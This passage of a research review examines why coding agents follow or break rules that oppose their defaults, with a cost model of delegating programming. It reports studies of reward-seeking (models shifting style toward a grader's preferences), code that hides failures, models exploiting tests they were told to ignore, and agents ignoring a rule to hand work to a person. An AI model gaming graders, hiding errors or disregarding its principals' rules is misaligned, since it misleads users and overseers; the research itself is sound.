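Bae and colleagues then tried steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model towards one kind of answer. They found the direction by comparing activations from prompts with and without a false claim. In code, steering towards the prompt succeeded in only 6% to 24% of the cases where the model had not already followed it, depending on the model and the set of problems. For the largest model, it succeeded in 6% to 11%. Steering the same model back towards its memory worked in 20% to 26% of cases. So the activations hold some usable information about which source the model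 will follow, but steering was an unreliable way to make it follow the prompt.

### Looking for the Python default

If a small group of components produced a default, it might be possible to turn the default off without retraining the model. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for such a group behind one of the best-known defaults, the tendency of code models to write Python when the prompt names no language.

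The researchers used ten open models with between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters, and compared Python with Rust, C# and PHP. Most prompts ended with a tag naming the language, so the next token had to begin a function in that language. To compare Rust with Python, for example, they added up the probabilities of tokens that open Rust code and subtracted the total for tokens that open Python code. The result ranges from −1, when Python is certain, to +1, when Rust is certain.

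The scores for the two tags differed by about 1.6 on average, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a large language preference. Much of that difference must come from the model following the tag. With no tag, the models they tested leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and language, but far more weakly. Tuned models may also just follow tags better, which could explain their finding that the preference is about 12% larger after instruction tuning (post-training to follow instructions).

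The researchers began the search by replacing each component's output with its average and keeping the components whose replacement most reduced the preference for the tagged language. They then copied these components' activations from a Rust prompt into a Python one and looked for the smallest set that produced most of the effect. Finally, they checked whether that set produced more of the effect than random sets of the same size.

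An earlier version of the study, which kept 12 components, found a set that beat random sets in only one of 15 combinations, and neither copying activations nor steering ever changed the language the model wrote. With 40 components, six of the 15 combinations produced such a set, but the sets had no structure in common across models. In all 45 tests with tagged prompts, copying activations made Rust, C# or PHP more likely than Python twice, and steering changed the most likely next token nine times. Steering usually had to be so strong that it damaged the output. In one model, strong steering towards C# also put C# code into answers to unrelated prompts.

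So probably no single component controls the default. Both the earlier negative result and the newer, partly positive one depended on how many components the search could keep. Kumar and colleagues still consider prompting and fine-tuning the reliable ways to change the language. Neither they nor Bae and colleagues tested the much larger commercial models that most programmers use, because such experiments require access to a model's internals.

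### Other explanations for a broken rule

Besides a strong default, a model might break a rule because the rule is ambiguous, loses influence in a long session, or conflicts with other instructions. In the odds calculation, the default sets the starting odds, and each of these other causes makes the multiplier smaller. The default and the other causes can therefore act together, and one violation isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

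Ambiguity is a plausible reason for models to break vague rules. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) reports that models follow explicit, surface-level requirements much better than abstract ones, such as those about code quality. Even a rule that looks precise can be ambiguous. Tang told a model not to use urllib, a Python library for working with web addresses. In all nine runs, it wrote its own network connection but used a part of urllib to split up the address. Tang notes that the ban may have been too broad. Banning that part by name would show whether ambiguity was the cause, because if it was, the violation should disappear.

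Tang also wrote the same rules in three forms, from full sentences to a line of short tags, and found no detectable difference in how often models followed them. In every form, models broke rules that opposed a default more often than other rules. This counts against unclear wording as the main cause, but the rules that opposed defaults also required different things, some of which may have been harder to do. A better test would first measure whether a model uses single or double quotation marks on its own, then compare how well it follows equally clear rules requiring one or the other. If it broke only the rule that opposed its default, unclear wording couldn't be the reason. *Harness-IF* (2026) supports this kind of comparison by labeling each rule as matching, opposing or neutral to the model's default.

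Rules may also fade as a session grows, or drop out when the harness summarises it, so the first thing to check is whether the rule is still in the prompt. But fading can't explain Rana's results, because the ban and the question were only a few sentences long. Placing the same rule at different distances from the same task could measure the effect of fading in real work. Fading should weaken all rules with distance, including neutral ones, while a default should interfere with a rule even when it comes immediately before the task.

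The harness's instructions may also conflict with the user's. Some of the failures Tang recorded involved two rules that no program could satisfy together. One required CSS Modules, which keep a page's styling in a separate file, and the other required everything to be in one file. A developer can test for a conflict by saving the complete prompt, removing the competing instruction and running the task again. If the model still breaks the rule in a minimal harness with no conflicting instructions, a default is the better explanation.

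Priority between instructions can also cause the reverse problem, in which an agent fails its user by following a written rule too faithfully. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that follow an outdated project file even though the current code does something else. Models are trained to give system and user messages priority over text that tools return, partly to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages. The project file arrives as an instruction and the code arrives as tool output, so the agent follows the file. The paper proposes adding one sentence to the user's own instructions that gives existing code precedence.

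### Are models rewarded for code that doesn't crash?

Defensive code, like the function that returned 0 for a failed database query, may have a more specific cause in how models' code is scored during training. If human raters or simple tests mark a crash down more than a wrong result, training should favour programs that hide their failures. The LessWrong post about that function makes this argument, and *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) calls it the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis".

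Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files of similar length in the same languages. An automatic scanner found 0.435 serious problems of this general kind per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code, with the largest gap in code that suppresses errors. If models only copied the frequencies in human code, the two rates should have been about the same, so something else may be raising the AI rate. But the two groups of files could have come from different kinds of software, and a model's training data may contain more defensive code than Parris's human sample.

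An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI comes closer to the mechanism. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents about coding style. One copy's documents described a grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work in training) that gave higher scores to defensive error handling, while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred code that stops as soon as an error occurs. Another copy's documents swapped the two styles. The researchers did the same for quotation marks and for two ways of building a list.

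The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. On average across the three style choices and 14 coding tests, the models' code moved towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred, and the shift generally grew as reinforcement learning went on. So a model's information about what earns reward can change its coding style. But the grader's preferences in the documents were invented, and the experiment doesn't show that real graders reward hidden errors.

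The reward explanation therefore remains a conjecture. Parris proposes comparing models before and after training on human feedback. If the earlier version already writes as much defensive code, the habit probably comes from pretraining. A stronger test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks and tests, but penalise hidden failures in only one.

### Why defaults are useful

Every request leaves gaps, which the model fills with defaults. Kumar and colleagues argue that choosing Python is not a bug when a task could be done in several languages. They think the user's ability to change that choice is what matters.

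The usual choice is also often good engineering. When many projects share the same code, more people have had a chance to find its faults, and a new programmer is more likely to recognise it. DDP is the right choice in most programs like nanochat, even though it doesn't suit nanochat itself. A model that never assumed the standard design would need much longer instructions for ordinary work.

Departing from a default can also make the code worse. When Bae and colleagues' largest model switched to the replacement function, 45% of its solutions were wrong, compared with 12% when it kept using the old one. The problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the switch may not have caused the whole gap. Maveli and colleagues found that hints or example code in a prompt could make results worse when a model already knew the algorithm. So even when a model follows a request for an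 unusual design, the user may have more mistakes to find.

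## Calculating when delegation saves time

Within a few months, Karpathy went from writing nanochat mostly by hand to delegating most of his programming. Both choices can be right, and a short calculation helps show why.

Let H be the time a user would need to do a job alone, M the time to specify it and wait for the model, R the time to check the result, and w the probability that the result is acceptable. Suppose the user makes one attempt and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job by hand. The user always spends M + R, and with probability 1 − w spends H as well:

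expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Working alone takes H, so delegation is faster on average when

w > (M + R) / H

In an invented example, H = 120 minutes, M = 10 minutes, R = 20 minutes and w = 0.7. Delegating the job takes 10 + 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 66 minutes on average, a little over half the time it takes by hand. If w is only 0.2, the average is 126 minutes, which is longer than doing the job by hand. Delegation breaks even at w = (M + R)/H = 30/120 = 0.25.

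So a model that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth trying, as long as an attempt takes little time compared with the job. On a 30-minute job with the same overhead, no model can save time, because the user has already spent 30 minutes by the end of the check.

### The same calculation on office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time OpenAI's models could save professionals if they "try 1 time, then fix it", meaning that an expert assesses the model's work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough. On 220 tasks from a benchmark covering 44 occupations, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess someone else's. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes,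 which is 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. Leaving out the time for assessing and redoing the work would make GPT-5 90 times as fast.

Delegation breaks even on these tasks when w is about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the experts down, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have saved them about 2% of their time.

Some of the assumptions understate the time that models save. Graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the expert's, so a less demanding user would have a higher w. A user can also often repair a bad result without starting again. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) therefore varies the time lost to a failure from nothing to a full redo, which puts GPT-5's speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure is also the limit for a model that never fails, if it runs at GPT-5's speed and experts still spend 109 minutes checking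 every result. But M here includes only the model's running time, not the time an expert would spend writing the request.

Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania presented the same quantities to a wider audience in *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing, 2026). He calls H "Human Baseline Time" and w "Probability of Success", and combines M and R into "AI Process Time". If a one-hour job takes half an hour to check, he advises delegating it only when success is very likely. For a ten-hour job, he suggests that several hours of working with the model could be worthwhile.

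Mollick also works through a seven-hour task with GPT-5.2, which tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time. He assumes an hour of checking and gets an average saving of three hours. Before subtracting the time spent writing the prompt, the formula gives a saving of about four hours, or 3.2 hours if checking takes the 109 minutes that Patwardhan and colleagues measured.

### Trying the program instead of reading it

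A vibe coder replaces the review with a trial run. Suppose that in the two-hour job the trial takes 2 minutes, instead of 20 for the review, and catches half of the bad results. Out of 100 attempts, 70 are acceptable, 15 are bad and get caught, and 15 are bad and stay in use. The expected time is 10 + 2 + 0.15 × 120 = 30 minutes, compared with 66 minutes with a review.

The missed faults still have to be paid for. If each eventually costs D minutes on average, the full cost is 30 + 0.15D. Assuming that a review would have caught everything, skipping it wins only if

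30 + 0.15D < 66, so D < 240 minutes

Lijo calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost: the time saved (here 36 minutes) divided by the extra faults let through (here 0.15 per job).

| Average cost of a missed fault | Do it alone | Delegate and review | Delegate and try it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 120 | 66 | 31.5 |
| 4 hours | 120 | 66 | 66 |
| 10 hours | 120 | 66 | 120 |
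| 40 hours | 120 | 66 | 390 |

(Expected minutes per job, with the cost of missed faults included.)

This calculation puts numbers on the usual advice about vibe coding. Fowler's *Vibe Coding* recommends it for disposable software used only by its author or by a few collaborators who accept the risks. A fault in such a program might waste a few minutes before someone notices and asks for a fix. If the same fault wastes five minutes for each user, D reaches the 240-minute limit at 48 users. Keeping the program in use for longer also raises D, because the fault has more time to cause harm.

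D is an average, so rare disasters can dominate it. If one missed fault in 100 leaks a password and takes 40,000 minutes to fix, roughly four months of one person's work, that fault alone adds 400 minutes to D. A user who has never had a serious fault may therefore badly underestimate D. Patwardhan and colleagues leave catastrophic mistakes out of their time estimates, although graders put about 3% of GPT-5's failures in that category.

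Users can also lower D. ezyang (2026) suggests several ways to do this for the tool tlparse, such as keeping experimental features separate from stable ones and letting people return to an older version when an update breaks something. The code may be just as faulty, but it hardly needs a line-by-line review if someone can undo a mistake in two minutes.

When a programmer skips the review, other people often have to deal with any fault that gets through. Suppose D is 600 minutes, of which the programmer spends 60 and colleagues spend the rest. Without the review, the programmer then spends 39 minutes on average instead of 66, but the programmer and colleagues together spend 120. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a general model of workers and their employers. In the model, a worker can rationally delegate too much and check too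 little, and the employer can end up worse off than without AI.

In their model, small differences in skill at checking can also lead a worker to switch from doing a job alone to delegating it, or from checked to unchecked delegation. For the two-hour job, delegation with review is worthwhile only if R is below 74 minutes, so a programmer who needs 70 minutes to check the code should always delegate it and one who needs 80 never should. Near that threshold, the choice makes little difference to the programmer's own time, but it may matter a lot to an employer who bears most of D.

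### How sure the user must be about w

Better models make it reasonable to skip review on more important software. If w rises from 0.7 to 0.95 in the two-hour job, only 2.5% of jobs end with a missed fault, and the limit on D increases from 4 hours to 14. But a user who believes w is 0.95 when it is 0.7 will skip reviews that are worth doing.

Users can also choose how much to review. Lijo models review as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up a fault. In his example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses the user 600. If 30% of results are faulty, the best checking time is about 18 minutes. At 3% it is about 6 minutes, and below 0.85% checking takes more time than it saves. As long as the fault rate stays above 0.85%, a well-informed user who switches to a better model checks less and so saves time, but lets through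 faults at the same rate as before.

Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 results of the same kind, and find no fault in any of them, to be 95% confident that a model's fault rate is no higher than 0.85%. Few people will do that for their own projects, so the decision to stop reading usually rests on a guess about w. In Lijo's model, believing that faults are ten times rarer than they are wastes up to 33.5 minutes per job in this example, while believing they are ten times more common wastes about 7.

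### Unusual designs

An unusual design lowers w, because the model's default may outweigh the instruction, and raises M, because the user has more to explain. Suppose the two-hour job needs something like Karpathy's gradient routine, so that M rises from 10 to 25 minutes and w falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The expected time is now 25 + 20 + 0.7 × 120 = 129 minutes, nine minutes longer than doing the job by hand. The break-even value of w has also risen, from 0.25 to 0.375.

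A shorter explanation doesn't solve this. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5's results got worse. Mollick, by contrast, asked Claude Code for an adventure game in one short prompt and got a complete one, with art. He attributed this partly to not needing anything specific. Almost any playable game would have been acceptable, so w was high and M was tiny.

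Whether delegation saves time also depends on the user's expertise. For Karpathy, H for a small change to nanochat was perhaps a minute, less than the time it takes to write the request. A newcomer to the same code would have a much larger H, but would also take longer to check the result and might miss more errors.

### Automatic tests and second reviewers

Good automatic tests catch faults without taking up the user's time. If tests and the 2-minute trial together catch 90% of bad results in the original job, instead of half, only 3% of jobs end with a missed fault. The expected time is then 12 + 0.27 × 120 = 44.4 minutes plus 0.03D, which is less than a full review takes if D is below 720 minutes (12 hours, up from 4). The agent can also run the tests and fix what fails before the user sees anything, which raises w.

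Somebody has to write the tests, though, unless they already exist, as Bun's did. If writing them takes an extra hour, that is more than the 54 minutes that delegation saves on a single two-hour job, but the tests can save time overall if the user delegates many jobs on the same program.

Using a program for a long time can reveal faults that a 2-minute trial would miss. Willison said in May 2026 that he valued two weeks of daily use more than a project's tests and documentation, since a model can now generate both in half an hour. This check takes almost no extra time for someone who wants to use the program anyway. But it won't reveal a password stored where strangers can read it, and people who rely on the program in the meantime may be harmed by its mistakes.

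Developers also give some of the review to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one developer who had models from different companies audit one another's work, and others who still checked the code themselves after several rounds of agent review. Agent review lowers R, but how many faults it catches depends on how thoroughly the reviewing agent checks. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs written by a smaller model, 30% of which contained a planted error. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it missed no errors. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed.

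### Retries and parallel agents

Another attempt takes M + R and has a chance w of saving H, so it saves time on average under the same condition as the first. With w = 0.7, allowing a second attempt before falling back on manual work cuts the expected time from 66 minutes to about 50. With w = 0.2, a second attempt raises the expected time from 126 minutes to about 131.

This assumes that w stays the same after a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues think it probably rises, because the user learns what to change in the prompt. But a failure is also evidence that the job is hard for the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem in 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They solved 61%, because the model almost never solved about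 a third of the problems. So after a failure, the user should compare the break-even point with the next attempt's chance of success, which may be well below the original w.

Retries are riskier when the check is weak, because each attempt gives a bad program another chance to pass. Suppose the user with the two-hour job keeps retrying until a program passes the 2-minute trial. With w = 0.7, the passing program is acceptable 82% of the time (0.7 out of 0.85). With w = 0.2, it is acceptable only a third of the time (0.2 out of 0.6), however many attempts the user makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same problem with real tests. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested.

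Running agents in parallel mainly saves waiting time. If the user can spend 6 of the 10 minutes in M on something else, the two-hour job takes 60 minutes of attention instead of 66. The user still has to review the code, and three agents produce three times as much of it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much adding processors can speed up a program. If a fifth of a job needs new human thinking, the whole job can be at most five times as fast, even with unlimited agents.

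Supervising agents also takes time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at Microsoft Research. Most typically ran three sessions at once, and all 14 described extra work in coordinating and monitoring them. One let agents work on overlapping parts of the same project, then spent longer reconciling the differences than the jobs would have taken one after another.

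A user who gives one agent a long job can check its work at several points instead of only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models this choice as a tradeoff between the time each check takes and the time needed to diagnose an early mistake, correct it and redo the work built on it. The same reasoning applies to Sumner's small trial before the full port of Bun.

### What the formula leaves out

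The formula covers only the time until the user accepts the code, but later changes may take longer if the code is tangled or the user never understood it. In the two-hour job, delegation with review saves 54 minutes. If the program later needs six changes and each takes ten minutes longer than it would have in the user's own code, the extra hour more than cancels the saving. A program that nobody will ever change avoids this extra time, which is another reason disposable software suits vibe coding.

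The formula leaves out learning and enjoyment. Writing code by hand teaches the programmer something, which can lower both H and R on the next job. A user who delegates everything misses this learning and may slowly become worse at checking. A programmer who likes writing code and hates reviewing it may also reasonably prefer 120 minutes of writing to 66 minutes that include reviewing.

The formula also assumes that the user would otherwise have done the job by hand. Many vibe-coded programs would never have existed, because their makers can't program or wouldn't have spent the time. In those cases the user doesn't save H and can't realistically fall back on doing the job by hand, so delegation is worthwhile if the program is worth the effort of getting it. If a request and a trial take 12 minutes and succeed 70% of the time, a harmless program has to be worth only about 17 minutes of the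 user's time. Mollick's adventure game took three prompts, including two to test and publish it. Making it by hand might have taken weeks, but he probably didn't save that time, because he was unlikely to have spent it on the game.

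## Controlled tests of rules that oppose a model's defaults

A coding agent that follows a rule may only be doing what it would have done anyway. To find out how well a rule overrides a default, researchers have to observe the same choice with and without the rule.

Early work measured only the models' defaults. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, all now old, 525 Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, and all eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often. For 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use NumPy, at least one of the models' answers did.

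The researchers then let the models choose the language too. The models wrote Python for at least 90% of ordinary tasks. For five projects that Python suits badly, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly, it was still the most common choice in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust for these projects. When the researchers asked each model for the best language for each project, its first recommendation matched its most-used language in only 7 of the 40 cases.

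The models had no instructions to do anything else, so none of this was disobedience. Agents working in real projects also use a wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* counted 3,988 external libraries in 26,760 proposed changes, though many of these had probably been chosen for the projects already. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) comes closer to a test of obedience. Eight newer models received a prompt to use a particular library, and in 24% of trials the model never opened it. Stronger models used the library more.

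### Running the task without the rule

*Harness-IF*, a July 2026 benchmark from ByteDance's AI research group and two Chinese universities, covers both halves of the comparison. The researchers wrote 642 rules, many modelled on public project files, and built 60 coding jobs, each a conversation with several requests. Each job came with 25 to 35 rules, and the agent had occasion to follow or break 10 to 27 of them. Twelve models did every job three times, and the resulting 2,160 runs produced verdicts on 256 different rules.

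To find the defaults, the researchers ran tasks with one rule removed, using nine models. If at least five of the nine behaved the same way, that behaviour counted as the default. They then calculated two scores:

accuracy = rules followed / rules checked

against-default accuracy = against-default rules followed / against-default rules checked

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Against-default accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
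|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

(Six of the twelve models. The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

Across the twelve models, accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and accuracy on rules that opposed their defaults ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model did worse on those rules, by 5.81 points on average.

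That average makes the difference look smaller than it is, because the against-default rules also count towards overall accuracy. They account for 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, or 51.7%. Call against-default accuracy A and accuracy on all the other rules B. If each model has about the same share of against-default verdicts, then

accuracy = 0.517A + 0.483B

B − A = (accuracy − A) / 0.483 = 5.81 / 0.483 ≈ 12 points

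So the average model followed about 72% of the rules that opposed a default and 84% of the rest. Models were considerably more likely to break a rule that opposed a default, but they also broke about one in six of the other rules, so a broken rule is weak evidence that it opposed a default.

The labels are less reliable than the method suggests, because only 44.1% of the against-default verdicts concern rules labelled from the runs without the rule. Another 46.5% rely on labels that the researchers had assigned earlier, and the origin of the rest is unknown. When the researchers used only labels from the runs, the gap between the two scores rose from 5.81 to 11.8 points. Some of the rules labelled by hand may not have opposed a default very strongly.

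The scoring also depends heavily on another model, GPT-5.2, which helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts by a majority of three votes. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 116 verdicts, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 62.1%, which is not much better than chance. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, and neither is the ranking of models with similar scores.

The gap doesn't seem to come from the judge. On the 5,013 verdicts that scripts alone decided, every model again did worse on against-default rules than on all rules together, by 13.09 points on average. Since only 977 of those verdicts were on against-default rules, the gap between them and the other rules works out to about 16 points. But the two groups of rules also require different things, and some of the gap may exist because the against-default rules are harder to follow for other reasons.

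### Which rules fail and which instructions win

Models most often broke rules about their output, such as which language to use in the final message and whether they may add a document nobody requested. They followed 70.9% of these rules, compared with 76.0% of rules about the order of work, 79.2% of code-style rules and 82.6% of numerical limits. In one task that naturally invited an explanation, two agents wrote an extra document despite an explicit ban.

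Models followed 90.6% of rules phrased as preferences but only 76.0% of those phrased as commands. People may often state as preferences things that models already tend to do, so the gap doesn't show that asking gently works better.

The researchers also tested contradictory instructions, using nine mostly older models and four pairs of incompatible style rules. They put each pair's two rules in different places, then swapped them so that neither rule always had the better position. Rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied for the highest priority. These usually took priority over rules in tool descriptions, which in turn took priority over rules in skill descriptions, the texts that tell an agent when to use a stored set of instructions.

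So typed requests had no clear advantage over the project file, despite the AGENTS.md convention. A user who wants an exception to a project rule may do better to change the file or say explicitly that the request takes priority. Only six of the nine models showed the exact order.

### A study with far fewer failures

Tang, of the Chinese company Tencent, reported much better compliance in April 2026. The study covers 11 models and more than 830 calls, but the main count of failures comes from 247 runs. In each run, one model call designed a program, a second wrote it and a third checked it. Each task had six rules, two of which Tang had marked in advance as likely to oppose a model's habits. The models broke 46 of the 494 marked rules (9.3%) and one of the 988 conventional ones (0.1%).

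Of the 47 failures, 36 were the web-styling violations that Tang attributed to defaults. In the task that required CSS Modules, the models wrote the styling directly into the page's code in 17 of 21 runs, but that task also had the conflicting single-file rule. The other task, which banned styling inside the page's code, is better evidence. The models broke that rule in 19 of 21 runs.

In a follow-up with eight rules unrelated to styling, Claude Opus broke only the urllib ban. It always followed the other seven, even those that opposed strong habits. These included bans on f-strings, the usual way to insert values into text in modern Python, and on pathlib, a common library for file paths. Tang's average of 9.3% therefore describes hardly any individual rule, because the models always followed most rules and nearly always broke a few.

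The two studies differ more in their overall failure rates than in the size of the effect. In Tang's study, the marked rules failed about 9 percentage points more often than the others, which failed 0.1% of the time. In *Harness-IF*, rules that opposed the model's defaults failed about 12 points more often than the others, which failed about 16% of the time.

Differences between the jobs explain much of this. The models Tang tested wrote one file under six rules, mostly about which tools to use. The agents in *Harness-IF* had to follow 25 to 35 rules across several requests, including rules about their own conduct and their final message. *Harness-IF* also chose its 60 jobs from 80 candidates partly because the models' results differed on them, which favours harder jobs.

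The scoring method probably matters too. Tang used scripts, which at first reported 73 failures, but later checks showed that 26 of these were false alarms, such as a banned word that appeared only in a comment. A model judge that made similar errors would lower the score on every type of rule, including the easy ones.

Tang also describes models that state a rule correctly in a plan and then break it in the code. Karpathy had seen something similar when Opus listed the style rules it had broken. Tang's supporting figures are modest. When a model checked the finished code, it disagreed with the scripts 40 times and was too lenient in 29 of those cases. Still, asking an agent whether it understands or followed a rule is a poor substitute for checking the code.

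### Does the wording matter?

All three of Tang's wordings had compliance rates between 96.3% and 97.2%, but most of the rules were so easy to follow that no wording could have improved the result.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (November 2026) avoids this problem by using a rule that no model would follow by accident. The agent had to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The experiment covered 86 tasks and four ways of wording the rule, with three repetitions of each. Claude Opus 5 complied 64.2% to 78.0% of the time, depending on the wording, and Claude Sonnet 5 complied 17.3% to 71.6% of the time. Both complied most often with the prescriptive wording.

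So wording can matter a great deal, especially for the weaker of two models. Even with the best wording, Opus 5 left out the comment more than a fifth of the time. The rule is unambiguous and takes one short line to follow, so these failures are hard to attribute to misunderstanding or difficulty. The problem persists in newer models, and compliance is no better in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports a mean of 59.8% there.

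### Rules over a long session

Vibe coders usually make more than one request. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 projects that grew over an average of seven requests, with about 13 rules in force at each request. The models followed between 60.6% and 80.4% of the rules. The best was GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu AI, where some of the researchers work.

Turns that met every rule were much rarer, at 12.7% for GLM-5.2. If each of 13 rules had an independent 80.4% chance of being met, the figure would be about 6% (0.804¹³). The failures therefore seem to cluster in some turns, as one would expect if each choice influences the next.

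Compliance fell as the sessions went on. GLM-5.2 went from 85.8% in the first two turns to 76.1% in turns nine and ten, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 72.4% to 49.7%. Some of the drop may come from the projects themselves, since only the longest ones reached turn nine and the code had grown by then. Compliance fell less for rules in the project file than for rules in the user's requests. When a user replaced an earlier rule, models followed the replacement less often than an entirely new rule. Wen and colleagues think the old rule probably interferes because it is still in the conversation.

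This benchmark doesn't record which rules opposed a default, so it can't show whether compliance with those rules declines faster. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, though it studied ordinary chat instead of coding. It kept only rules that models broke in at least 70% of answers when not told about them, such as a rule that every response must be snarky. With a single such rule, stated once at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% over 50 turns. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its opening level and then declined faster than before.

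That pattern suggests that the rule's influence fades and the model returns to its usual behaviour. Canaverde and colleagues had no comparison group of rules that matched the defaults, so they couldn't confirm this.

### Telling a model to ignore part of its prompt

Some rules forbid a model from using certain information rather than from writing code in a certain way. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five small models 148 hard Python tasks. One version of the prompt included the tests that would decide whether the code was correct. Another included the same tests and an order not to use them.

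The ban made almost no difference to the scores. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 23.6% of the tasks without the tests, 54.7% with them, and 56.8% with both the tests and the ban. The other four models showed much the same pattern. The researchers conclude that models routinely override such bans.

However, some of the models changed their code in response. Compared with its code written without tests, Ministral-8B added about 28 lines on average when it was allowed to use the tests and about 9 when it was not. Phi-4's code also moved back towards its original version. GPT-5 nano showed no significant change. So at least some models seem to have partly obeyed, perhaps by no longer copying from the tests, while still benefiting from what the tests revealed about the right answer.

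It isn't clear what would count as fully obeying an instruction to ignore the tests, because the tests are still in the prompt. In this experiment, only leaving them out removed the advantage. It makes sense to do the same when an agent is meant to write code without being guided by the tests used to evaluate it.

### Following the rules without writing better programs

An agent could obey a project's context file perfectly and still be no better at finishing its work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the developers' context file. The file raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Files that the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate slightly, which could also be due to chance, and raised the cost of a task by more than 20%.

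The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This is a large departure from the default, though projects that mention uv are presumably also set up for it. With context files, agents also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which are common in these files, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

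*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a later experiment with two agents and three Python projects, also detected no gain in correctness, though it could not rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. One way of supplying the context did reduce how often agents ran the full test suite needlessly.

Context files can still be useful despite these results. Such experiments test whether a program works, but a team may want single quotes or a particular library for other reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

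An agent can score lower because it obeys a rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents on small projects in November. They passed 98.2% of hidden tests without a rules file and 90.9% with one. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex, which was running GPT-6.1 Sol. Two of the rules happened to conflict. One called for idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the other was to do exactly what the task specified. The other three agents followed the task, which was also what the hidden tests checked. Codex's lower score may therefore reflect a different reading of contradictory rules more than poorer programming.

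### Tested remedies and untested advice

The simplest remedy is to make sure the rule reaches the model. Some open-source projects have policies on AI-written contributions, and *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether four agents followed them. Without help, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Three of the four disclosed their use of AI more often when the prompt included a reminder or quoted the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate rose from 37% to 77%, and GPT-5.5's from 40% to 76%.

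But compliance with another rule, which required the agent to hand the work over to a person, was 0% for every agent in every condition, even when the prompt quoted the rule. Unlike disclosure, which adds a step to the job, a handoff requires the agent to stop. Finishing the task may be one of an agent's strongest defaults, although the experiment didn't measure that separately.

Repeating a rule has had mixed results. Tang compared a model that received both the design and the original rules with one that received only the design. Claude Opus met 94.4% of the rules either way, but each group had only about 12 runs, so the comparison could have missed a difference of several points. The plan for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* included a version that restated the rule at every step, which would have tested repetition directly on longer jobs, but that version never ran. Canaverde and colleagues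 saw a recovery after introducing a new rule, which makes it plausible that repetition could help, but they didn't repeat an old rule.

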